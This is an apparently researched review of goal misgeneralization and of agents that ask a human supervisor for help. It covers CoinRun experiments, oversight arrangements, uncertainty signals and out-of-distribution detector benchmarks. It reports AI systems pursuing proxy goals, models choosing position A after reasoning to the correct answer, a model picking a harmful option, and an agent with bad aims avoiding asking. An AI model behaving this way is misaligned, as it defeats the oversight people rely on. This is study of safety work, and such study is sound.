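# Asking a human supervisor when an AI system has learned the wrong goal: when it works and when it fails

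## Goal misgeneralization and the idea of asking a supervisor

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Designers can check a policy only in the situations they have at hand, but the agent meets others in use. This difference between the situations in training and in use is called a distribution shift. If a second goal earned the same reward as the intended one throughout training, the agent may have learned the second goal, and nobody may notice until the agent meets a situation where the two goals require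 different actions. One proposed remedy is to let the agent stop in such situations and ask a supervisor, the person or system that answers its questions.

### The coin and the wall

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over walls and gaps, avoids enemies, and receives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorizing a sequence of moves does not help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. An agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from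 the University of California, Berkeley. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still jumping the gaps and avoiding the enemies. "Go right" is a proxy goal, meaning one that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

Scores on the altered levels can mislead, because an agent that runs to the right will reach many coins by accident. A later paper, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It calls it plausible that the whole difference came from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's reward. An agent can therefore reach the coin in more than half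 of the levels without learning anything about coins.

It is harder to say what the agent has learned instead. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. Inspecting an agent's internals may therefore not reveal a single learned goal.

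Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in different settings. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training a partner that knew the order often showed the way. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own past rewards. In another example, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which contains no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" This behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least once before answering", so asking can itself misgeneralize, like any other learned behaviour.

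### Incompetence and bad rewards

Many failures under distribution shift are plain incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure was mild, because an agent that stands still or moves at random in this environment usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the wrong partner scored far below zero. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system's behaviour fits some other goal and the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, with at most a little tuning.

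The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased model of what is rewarded. Improving the model of the world reduces incompetence, but it also makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong goal. A wrong goal is also harder to notice than incompetence, because the agent can still act skillfully. The CoinRun agent looks like a skilled player until it passes the coin.

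A badly written reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns, which is high if the reward is at fault and low in goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun reward was correct because the agent received it only for getting the coin. If the designers had rewarded distance travelled to the right, the agent that skips the coin would have scored well, and they would have had to rewrite the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system. Outside games, it may be hard to tell which one is present. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They leave open which fault was responsible. The model may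 have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried that over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer too.

### Ambiguity that training data cannot settle

The obvious fix is more varied training, which works in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew that they needed to vary the coin's position.

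Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to remove the need for such foresight. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can perform badly on the true goal there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy then loses at most 0.01 of average return, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may stop at exactly that policy. Their method replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and that of the best policy for the level. An agent that pursues only the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary keeps choosing them. In theory this rules out goal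 misgeneralization, up to a small tolerance. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training but still failed at times. The approach requires distinguishing levels that designers can access before deployment and in which the reward is reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that other assumptions may be necessary where no such level is accessible, and there they cite work on asking an expert.

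Plaut gives the clearest example of such a case. A robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients throughout training. When the robot is later put to use, someone has left a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. If designers add vases to the training data, the same problem returns with the next object they did not think of, and with situations that did not exist during training. More computation or a larger network would not help, because the robot lacks a fact about what people want, and that fact has to come from outside.

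In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if, under every training distribution, both objectives make the same policies optimal. If the objectives also diverge badly outside those distributions, a training method that may return any policy that is capable in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective there. The lemma concerns methods that favor no capable policy over another, but real training does favor some.

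Researchers can study an agent's preferences among possible goals, but those preferences are a poor substitute for knowing which goal the designer intended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, tended to follow shape more than colour, and partly reflected goals from earlier stages of training. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent favoured colour instead. Trained to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, though the designer may have wanted it to seek lines.

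Language models can likewise succeed in training and then fail later, at least when researchers build them to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prepared a small model to mix two patterns of behaviour. One answered questions under label A and refused them under label B, and the other did the reverse. Further training on label A raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero because the model now refused to answer them. The setup is artificial and shows only that such a failure is possible.

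### Three arrangements of oversight

If the missing information must come from a supervisor, someone has to decide when the supervisor gets involved. Under the strictest arrangement, the supervisor checks every action before it takes effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this "in the loop", because the system produces no output without the human's contribution, and adds that a person who approves as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports signs that approval of each action is already under strain in deployed agents, and mentions research that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. Plaut objects that there will not be enough people to check every system, and that a human may respond too slowly to verify each action in time. Another AI system could do the checking,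 but it could also misgeneralize.

A supervisor can also let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Work on robots that learn from human corrections calls this "human-gated" control, and *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) points out that the human has to watch the robot continuously to know when to step in. Goal misgeneralization is hard to catch this way because the agent's behaviour looks competent until the learned and intended goals diverge. A supervisor still has time to act after seeing the CoinRun agent jump over the coin, but may not have time after seeing the coffee robot's arm swing towards the vase.

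In the remaining arrangement, the agent, or a rule attached to it, determines when to stop and ask. *ThriftyDAgger* calls this "robot-gated" and has the robot request help when a state is unlike those it has met before or when it predicts that it will probably fail. This saves human effort, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method is only as good as the robot's estimates of novelty and likely failure. Agents built on language models usually use an escalation trigger. In examples from *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent runs on its own until it encounters sensitive data or an operation it cannot undo, or until its confidence falls below a threshold.

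Deployed systems mix the three. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that new users of its programming agent Claude Code approve each step, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The study also found that on complex tasks the agent pauses to ask more often than its users interrupt it. Those counts don't measure whether it asks at the right moments.

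Plaut argues for an agent that asks for help, largely by ruling out the alternatives. Training cannot cover every situation, even clever generalization cannot resolve every ambiguity, and constant supervision does not scale. Supervision on request might let one person oversee many systems. Because that person needs time to respond, the agent also needs a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, to follow in the meantime. Plaut considers the objection that enough agents would overwhelm any supervisor. He replies that people should not deploy agents they cannot even partially supervise, at least where the stakes are high, but admits that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway. He also accepts that an agent with bad aims would probably avoid asking, and proposes the method as part of training rather than as a way to catch such an agent afterwards.

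The argument shows that information has to come from outside, but not that the agent should choose when to seek it. When humans approve or interrupt an agent's actions, they keep that choice. An agent that asks must make it using the same learned system whose goal is in doubt. An agent that has learned "go right" meets no obstacle when the coin is behind it, so it has no obvious reason to ask. To create one, Shah and colleagues had already suggested keeping several policies that all fit the training data and deferring to humans wherever the policies disagree. In CoinRun, ideally, one policy would head for the coin and another for the wall. Shah and colleagues also warned that a system that requires unanimity may ask far too often. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tests asking for help in CoinRun.

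### From the question to the correction

A query prevents a mistake only if the agent notices that it needs help, asks before the harm occurs, gets the right answer from the supervisor, and acts on it. The probability that a query prevents the mistake is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Take 1,000 situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different actions. Suppose that the agent notices the need in 60% of them, asks in time in 90% of those, receives the right answer to 80% of its timely questions, and always does as the answer directs. Then

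0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.432,

and asking corrects about 43% of the cases, although only one of the four figures looks poor. In 400 of the 1,000 situations the agent never notices anything, so even a perfect supervisor could not lift the result above 60%. In another 108 the supervisor gives a wrong answer and the agent obeys it.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 80% is the supervisor's accuracy on the questions that this agent asks in time. A supervisor who is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions may do worse on these, since unfamiliar situations are often hard for people too. Changing one factor can also change a later one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better detector raises the share of noticed cases from 60% to 80%. If the other factors stayed the same, asking would now correct 576 cases out of 1,000. But if the 200 newly noticed cases are difficult,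 and the supervisor answers only half of the questions about them correctly, the total is 522. Multiplying measurements of the separate steps can therefore give the wrong total if they were taken on different sets of cases.

Asking late matters less when the agent can recover from its mistake. In CoinRun it usually can, since an agent that has passed the coin can often turn back. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both favoured getting better at chopping. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. In a variant where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct, an irreversible error that nothing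 it learned afterwards could make up for.

Plaut prefers the word "irreparable", because people can repair some things they cannot undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases as irreversible actions that always warrant human approval. Many of these would not count as irreversible errors in the strict sense if a backup, a correction or a refund could repair the damage. The broader list still has an advantage as a rule for when to ask, because an agent can apply it without first judging how bad the damage would be.

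When errors are strictly irreversible, an average such as 43% is also the wrong measure. An agent that meets five dangerous situations, each with an independent 43.2% chance of correction, is corrected in all five about 1.5% of the time. Even with a 99% chance per situation, it would be corrected in all of a hundred situations only 37% of the time.

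## How an agent detects that it should ask, and tests in CoinRun

An agent that asks for help needs a rule for deciding, at every time step, whether to act or ask. Most rules compute one number, called a signal, from the current situation, and the agent asks when the signal crosses a threshold. The signal comes from either the policy's output or a separate model of the training data.

### Signals and what they measure

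A policy network gives each available action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the agent samples its action from them. The simplest signal for when to ask is the highest of these probabilities. A probability of 0.95 on jumping indicates high confidence. If the most likely action gets only 0.3, the probability is spread across several actions, and this may be a good time to ask.

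Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. For n actions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. With three actions and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10.

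Signals of this kind can rank the same situations differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same highest probability as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but lower entropy (0.69 against 1.04). In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also test the margin between the two most probable actions, which reverses the entropy ranking because the top two actions tie in the first case. An agent may also ask at different moments depending on whether it uses the highest logit or the highest probability, because adding 10 to every logit raises the highest logit by 10 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

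An ensemble is a group of models that researchers train for the same task, for instance on different samples of the same data. The signal is the disagreement among the models. In the version that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested, M models each predict the next state of the environment, and the score is the spread of their predictions,

D = (1/M) × (‖ŝ₁ − s̄‖² + … + ‖ŝ_M − s̄‖²),

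where ŝ₁ to ŝ_M are the predictions and s̄ is their average. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to drift apart where they had little. An ensemble of policies applies the same idea to actions. It is the closest practical relative of the proposal by Shah and colleagues to defer to humans wherever policies that all fit the training data disagree.

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unlike the training data a situation is, without using the policy's output. A common one, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), trains a network f to map every training observation close to a fixed centre c, so that familiar observations fill a small sphere. The score of a new observation x is its distance from the centre, ‖f(x) − c‖. The input can be the raw image or the agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the last layer of the policy network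 before its output. With features as input, the detector can measure unfamiliarity only in what the policy network has extracted from the image. Proofs about safe asking also rely on a distance of this sort and assume that the agent can compute it exactly.

### Setting the threshold

Trinh and colleagues set the threshold for asking by running their trained agent on ordinary training levels, recording the signal at every time step and computing percentiles. The highest action probability falls below its 20th percentile on 20% of these steps, so an agent that asks whenever it is below that value will ask on about 20% of steps in familiar levels. With Deep SVDD, high scores are the suspicious ones, so the agent asks when the score is above the 80th percentile.

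This procedure needs no examples of the unfamiliar situations. Without them, it determines only how often the agent asks when nothing is wrong, not which percentile will catch most of the real problems. Danesh and colleagues choose the percentile by running a simulation on the training tasks. They train a weaker copy of the agent on less data, let the full agent act as its supervisor, and keep the threshold that gives the best results for this pair. The simulation is realistic only if the copy fails about as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will fail in use, so designers need a rough idea in advance of how well the real agent will perform.

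Percentiles also offer a quick check on whether a signal reacts to a distribution shift. If the new levels made the policy less decisive, more than 20% of its steps there should fall below the 20th percentile from training. In levels with moved coins, Trinh and colleagues found that a threshold at the pth percentile gave an ask-for-help rate very close to p%, about the same as in training. Over whole levels, then, the agent was hardly less decisive than before. It could still have asked at different places in the level without changing the overall rate.

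### Why a policy with a wrong goal can be confident

Action probabilities show how strongly a policy favours one action over the others, given what it learned in training, including its goal. An agent that has learned "go right" therefore has little uncertainty about jumping over a coin in the middle of the level and running on, even though the training data leave the goal ambiguous.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the agent has just jumped over the coin and can turn back or go on. A policy that seeks the coin turns back with probability 0.95, and a policy that seeks the wall goes on with probability 0.95. Both fit the training data. An agent that gave the two goals equal weight would assign each action a probability of 0.5, which gives the highest possible entropy for two actions (0.69), and would ask. But ordinary training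 produces a single policy, not an average of the two. If it produces the one that seeks the wall, the entropy is only 0.20.

Action uncertainty can also be high when the choice of action doesn't matter. On flat ground, walking and jumping both move the CoinRun agent to the right, so a policy may split its probability between them even though neither would be a mistake.

Low confidence is a more natural sign of incompetence than of a wrong goal. An agent that no longer has a working strategy will often spread its probability over many actions, but one that competently pursues a proxy goal can remain confident.

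An ensemble could in principle represent ambiguity about the goal, because each member can learn a different one, but this works only if they do. If ten networks train on levels where the coin is always beside the wall, and all ten learn to go right, they will still agree as they pass a coin that has been moved. Measuring an input's distance from the training data avoids this problem, since the distance doesn't depend on which goal the networks learned, but it responds to every kind of novelty. An unusual background may increase the distance more than a moved coin, even though only the coin changes what the agent should do.

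### Asking for one step at a time

Trinh and colleagues tested these signals on the CoinRun agent. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on levels with the coin at the far right. In place of a human supervisor, they used a second PPO agent trained on the test levels, where the coin's position is random. When the first agent played the test levels, the supervisor chose the first agent's action at each time step where the signal crossed the threshold. Each experiment used 1,000 random seeds.

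The researchers did not subtract a penalty for asking from the reward, because the right penalty depends on the application. Instead, they compared the methods' average reward at the same ask-for-help rate. An agent that always asks acts as the supervisor would, so a method could otherwise score higher just by asking more often.

The first tests used five signals from the policy's output: the highest probability, the highest logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the agent had sampled. The agent did better with any of these signals than without help, even when it asked very rarely. The signals did not differ significantly in performance.

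However, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, which was the real departure from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent has hardly any training data for standing at the wall, because in training it would have touched the coin there and ended the level. This would make the policy indecisive at the wall even if it did not detect that the coin was missing.

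The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, hoping it would flag the misplaced coin as soon as it appeared. They trained one detector on raw images and another on the agent's internal features. The feature detector did clearly better than the signals from the policy's output, but the image detector did only barely better. The researchers suggest that the image detector gained so little because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, so its position hardly affects the score of a whole image.

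The baseline for all of these methods was an agent that asks with a fixed probability at every time step, whatever it observes. This random asking significantly outperformed the five signals from the policy's output and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Help from a competent supervisor raises the score even when the agent asks at arbitrary moments, so comparing an agent that asks with one that never asks is a poor test of detection.

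Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking does well because it spreads questions over the whole level. If an agent asks at random on 30% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin, the probability that the supervisor chooses at least one of those ten actions is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An agent that asks the same number of questions but concentrates them at the wall may ask none near the coin. The detector that used the agent's features also triggered questions throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those questions and the appearance of a coin in the middle. It may therefore have outperformed the signals from the policy's output because it triggered questions earlier, not because it detected the coin.

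### Whether the agent's features contain the coin

Trinh and colleagues showed that a better rule was possible by training two asking policies with PPO directly on the test levels. At every step, each policy chose between the agent's action and the supervisor's. One took the raw image as input and the other took the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, including random asking, and even better than the supervisor playing alone. Neither is a usable method, since designers normally lack access to the situations that will cause trouble.

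The two policies had learned to ask in different situations. The policy that received the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on 0% when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the supervisor could choose whether to jump and how far. In many test levels, the coin was on a ledge, so an agent that asks at ledges still collects many coins, even if it ignores them when deciding whether to ask.

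Trinh and colleagues infer from this contrast that the agent's features do not represent the coin. Both asking policies trained with the same algorithm on the same levels, and both earned reward for getting the coin. The policy with access to the image learned to ask for help when the coin was present, so doing this was useful. If the features had contained the coin in an accessible form, the policy that relied on them should have learned to do the same. Instead, it learned to use ledges as its cue for asking, and it asked for help less often when the coin was present.

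The inference that the features leave out the coin is plausible but indirect, because PPO may have failed to find information about the coin that was there. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features alone whether a coin is in view. Still, there is good reason to expect the coin to be missing, because the wall always marked its position in training, so the policy could earn full reward using features that described the wall but not the coin.

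If two images differ only in the position of the coin and produce the same features, they also produce the same action probabilities, entropy and Deep SVDD score on those features, so no threshold on these measures can separate the images to decide when to ask. Trinh and colleagues conclude that any such method added to a trained agent has a fundamental limit, and that an asking rule must suit the algorithm that trained the agent. A detector that works on raw images avoids this limit, but it has to pick out the coin from everything else that varies.

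One possible remedy is to make the features richer during training. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues studied was also trained to predict its partner's relative position, although it earned no reward for following the partner. An objective like this makes the features encode information that the reward alone does not require. A designer could add a similar objective for coins, but this takes the same foresight as moving the coin in some training levels.

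### Handing over the rest of the level

A follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) instead gives the supervisor control for the rest of the level when the agent asks for help. Plaut, who summarizes the study and lists it as under submission, justifies the change by saying that in high-stakes applications a supervisor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

The study also changed the baseline. At the start of each level, its "Random" method gives the supervisor the whole level to play with probability p. The random baseline in the earlier study instead asked with a fixed probability at every time step. This study calls that method "Heuristic" and includes it among the methods under test.

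| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of help | One time step | Rest of the level |
| "Random" baseline | Asks at random time steps | Hands over random levels from the start |
| Highest action probability | Worse than asking at random time steps | One of the two best methods |
| Asking at random time steps | Better than action signals, about equal to Deep SVDD | The other of the two best methods |
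| Deep SVDD | About equal to the baseline | No better than the baseline |
| Ensemble | Not tested | No better than the baseline |

The highest action probability thus went from a poor signal to one of the best, and the longer handover probably explains much of the change. In the earlier study, when the agent asked for help at the wall, the supervisor could move it only one step back towards the coin, and the agent could then head for the wall again. With the longer handover, one question at the wall gives the supervisor enough time to go back and get the coin.

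Asking late also directs the supervisor's help to the levels that need it, because the agent has already failed to collect the coin there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent collects the coin by accident in 80 of 100 levels and runs past it in the other 20. A rule that asks only at the wall hands over exactly those 20 levels, and a perfect supervisor brings the total to 100. A rule that hands over 20 random levels at the start will, on average, include only 4 of the levels that needed help, for a total of 84.

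Asking at random time steps benefits from the same effect. If the agent asks with probability q per step, the chance that it has asked by step t is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. For q = 0.005, this is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. A level ends as soon as the agent gets the coin, so successful levels tend to be short and often end before the agent asks. An agent stuck at the wall stays in the level until time runs out, so it almost certainly asks. Plaut compares this to a person who decides to get help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

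This also suggests why Deep SVDD might do badly here. If its score depends mostly on features such as the background, which stay the same throughout a level, it will raise an alarm early in some levels and never in others. The levels in which it raises an alarm will then have little to do with the coin, as with the random baseline. Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually develop out-of-distribution detectors for. As for the ensemble, its members may all have learned to go right.

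Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best. Average returns in the study's plot are roughly between 8 and 10 out of 10, so even the unaided agent collected the coin in at least about four out of five levels. This left little room for any method to do much better than the others.

Plaut also points out that the heuristic works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. An agent standing at the wall loses only time, and that lost time triggers the question. He proposes a modified CoinRun in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. Waiting for signs of failure would be useless there, since the first sign would be the agent's death.

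Delay can be harmful for the sphere-visiting agent with the wrong partner, since every step it takes before asking could add to its loss. Google DeepMind (2022) notes that this agent can observe its negative reward. A rule could therefore make it ask when its reward falls below the usual level in training. This would limit the damage, but only after the first penalties, and it requires a reward that remains available after deployment. The rule would have no signal to use in CoinRun, because the agent receives no reward before it reaches the coin.

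### Detectors in wider benchmarks

Tests in CoinRun cover only one game and one kind of shift, a moved coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark with 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test tasks have larger grids, harder game levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. An asking policy can give control to the supervisor and take it back at any step, but it loses points for each step of help. During training, the policy has no access to the supervisor or the test tasks.

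Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that none was reliably best. The most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random steps again performed surprisingly well. Signals from the policy's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but this comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, which the researchers ran with default settings. In their appendix, the agent asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which is the reverse of the rule in the main text.

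The benchmark supports the suspicion that an agent's features are a poor basis for deciding when to ask. Danesh and colleagues trained additional asking policies directly on the test tasks to estimate an upper bound on performance. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observation did better than those limited to the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observations are simple and the features already capture most of what matters. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract.

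Some shifts were easy. In a grid world where the agent must get past lava, the best signals came close to the upper bound. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lethal edges separate confident moves from uncertain ones. Results were similar in a larger version of a key-and-door puzzle and in a climbing game with harder levels. But on the robot tasks, every method fell well short of the upper bound. When the robot arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best method scored 0.73, while the weakest of the upper-bound policies scored 0.83.

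The results also indicate that, in most of the benchmark, the threshold rules were too simple for a better threshold to fix. When Danesh and colleagues set the threshold with a test under the true conditions instead of the rehearsal, results changed little in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 environments.

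The YRC-Bench environments change many things at once. Mittag and colleagues instead inserted one fault at a time into LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and measured how well eight detectors distinguished faulty steps from normal ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

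| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | Statistics over recent steps | 0.999 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Statistics over recent steps | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Statistics over recent steps | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of the training data | 0.997 |
| Every movement larger than normal | Error in predicting the next state | 0.927 |
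| Engine command that sticks | Density of the training data | 0.919 |
| Movements that grow gradually larger | Error in predicting the next state | 0.869 |
| Readings that arrive late | Error in predicting the next state | 0.697 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Error in predicting the next state | 0.636 |

Detectors caught corrupted readings almost perfectly. They did worse when each reading was plausible by itself and only its relation to the agent's action was wrong. A late reading, for example, shows a state the spacecraft was in a few steps earlier. Detectors also did worse on small faults. For movements larger than normal, the best detector's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608 when the researchers reduced the severity setting from 0.8 to 0.1.

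A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm late. The detector that measures errors in predicting the next state had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 49 for the detector based on recent statistics. When no alarm came, the researchers recorded the maximum, 334 steps. They had set the prediction-error detector's threshold at the highest score in a held-out sample of normal data, so it almost never gave a false alarm but often gave no alarm.

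Later in 2026 the same researchers extended the test to fifteen detectors and six environments. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) proposes a detector that compares how well one model predicts each step forwards and another predicts it backwards. On average, it reached an AUROC of 0.958 and raised its alarm after 11 steps. A control version without the backward model had about the same AUROC and raised its alarm slightly sooner, and the researchers recommend this simpler version. The averages cover only the four faults that passed the researchers' checks in every environment, namely noise, readings that drop to zero, sudden shifts and stuck commands. When readings arrived late in LunarLander, the new detector's AUROC was only about 0.68.

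The threshold in this study was the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs. An agent that asked on every alarm would ask on about 5% of steps when nothing was wrong, or about 50 times in a run of 1,000 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of a burden each query is.

The study also identifies an error that can make a detector look better than it is. Many scores rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing has gone wrong, so comparing late, faulty steps with early, normal ones can make a detector seem to respond to the fault when its score is only rising with time. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a fault in the later part of runs that contained none. To remove the effect, Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty step with the same time step of a matching normal run. In LunarLander this lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Similarly, a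 CoinRun agent that asks mainly at the end of a level may be responding to its position or the time elapsed rather than to the coin.

None of these benchmarks changes only which goal is correct. YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but it tests a shift from easy levels to hard ones. The best detectors of 2026 flag transitions that are unlikely given the training data, and moving the coin produces hardly any. Gravity, the controls and the sensors work as before, so a model that predicts the next state would be correct at every step as the agent jumps over the coin and runs on to the wall.

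## Whether language-model agents ask when they should

The game-playing agents could ask for help only through a rule that researchers had added. An agent built on a language model can ask a question in plain words at any point, if someone is there to answer. Most tests of whether it does so withhold information that the task requires and count how often the agent asks for it. These tests measure the skill of asking, but they don't give the agent a wrong goal. An agent that has learned a wrong goal could have this skill and not use it, because it may already have all the information it needs to pursue that goal. A low score is therefore evidence against asking as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, but a high score shows only that the agent can ask for missing information, which is just one of the things the remedy requires.

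### Goal misgeneralization in language models

Early in 2026 Plaut wrote that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. He cited Shah and colleagues, though their paper also describes the language model Gopher asking needless questions because of its prompt, not its training. Plaut also explained that trained language models are hard to test because their original training data are vast and usually secret, so researchers can rarely tell which situations are new to a model.

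Experiments later in the year got around this by adding another round of training on data the researchers controlled. In one experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, each question was labeled with a year. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 improved the model's performance on that year's questions, but it still underperformed on those labeled 2026 and 2027. Here too, the researchers had built the competing patterns into the model beforehand, so the wrong goal did not arise by itself.

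In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 0.26 to 0.94. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training.

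Several of the affected models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B often wrote out reasoning that reached the correct number and then selected A anyway. A simple check for the right number in the reasoning detected this on 19% of the test questions, while a language model used as a judge detected it on 66%, so the true rate is uncertain. Either figure fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the system could still have achieved the intended goal. The bias toward A also spread beyond mathematics. On a single question that offered a harmful option and an honest one, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was in position A and in none when it was in position B.

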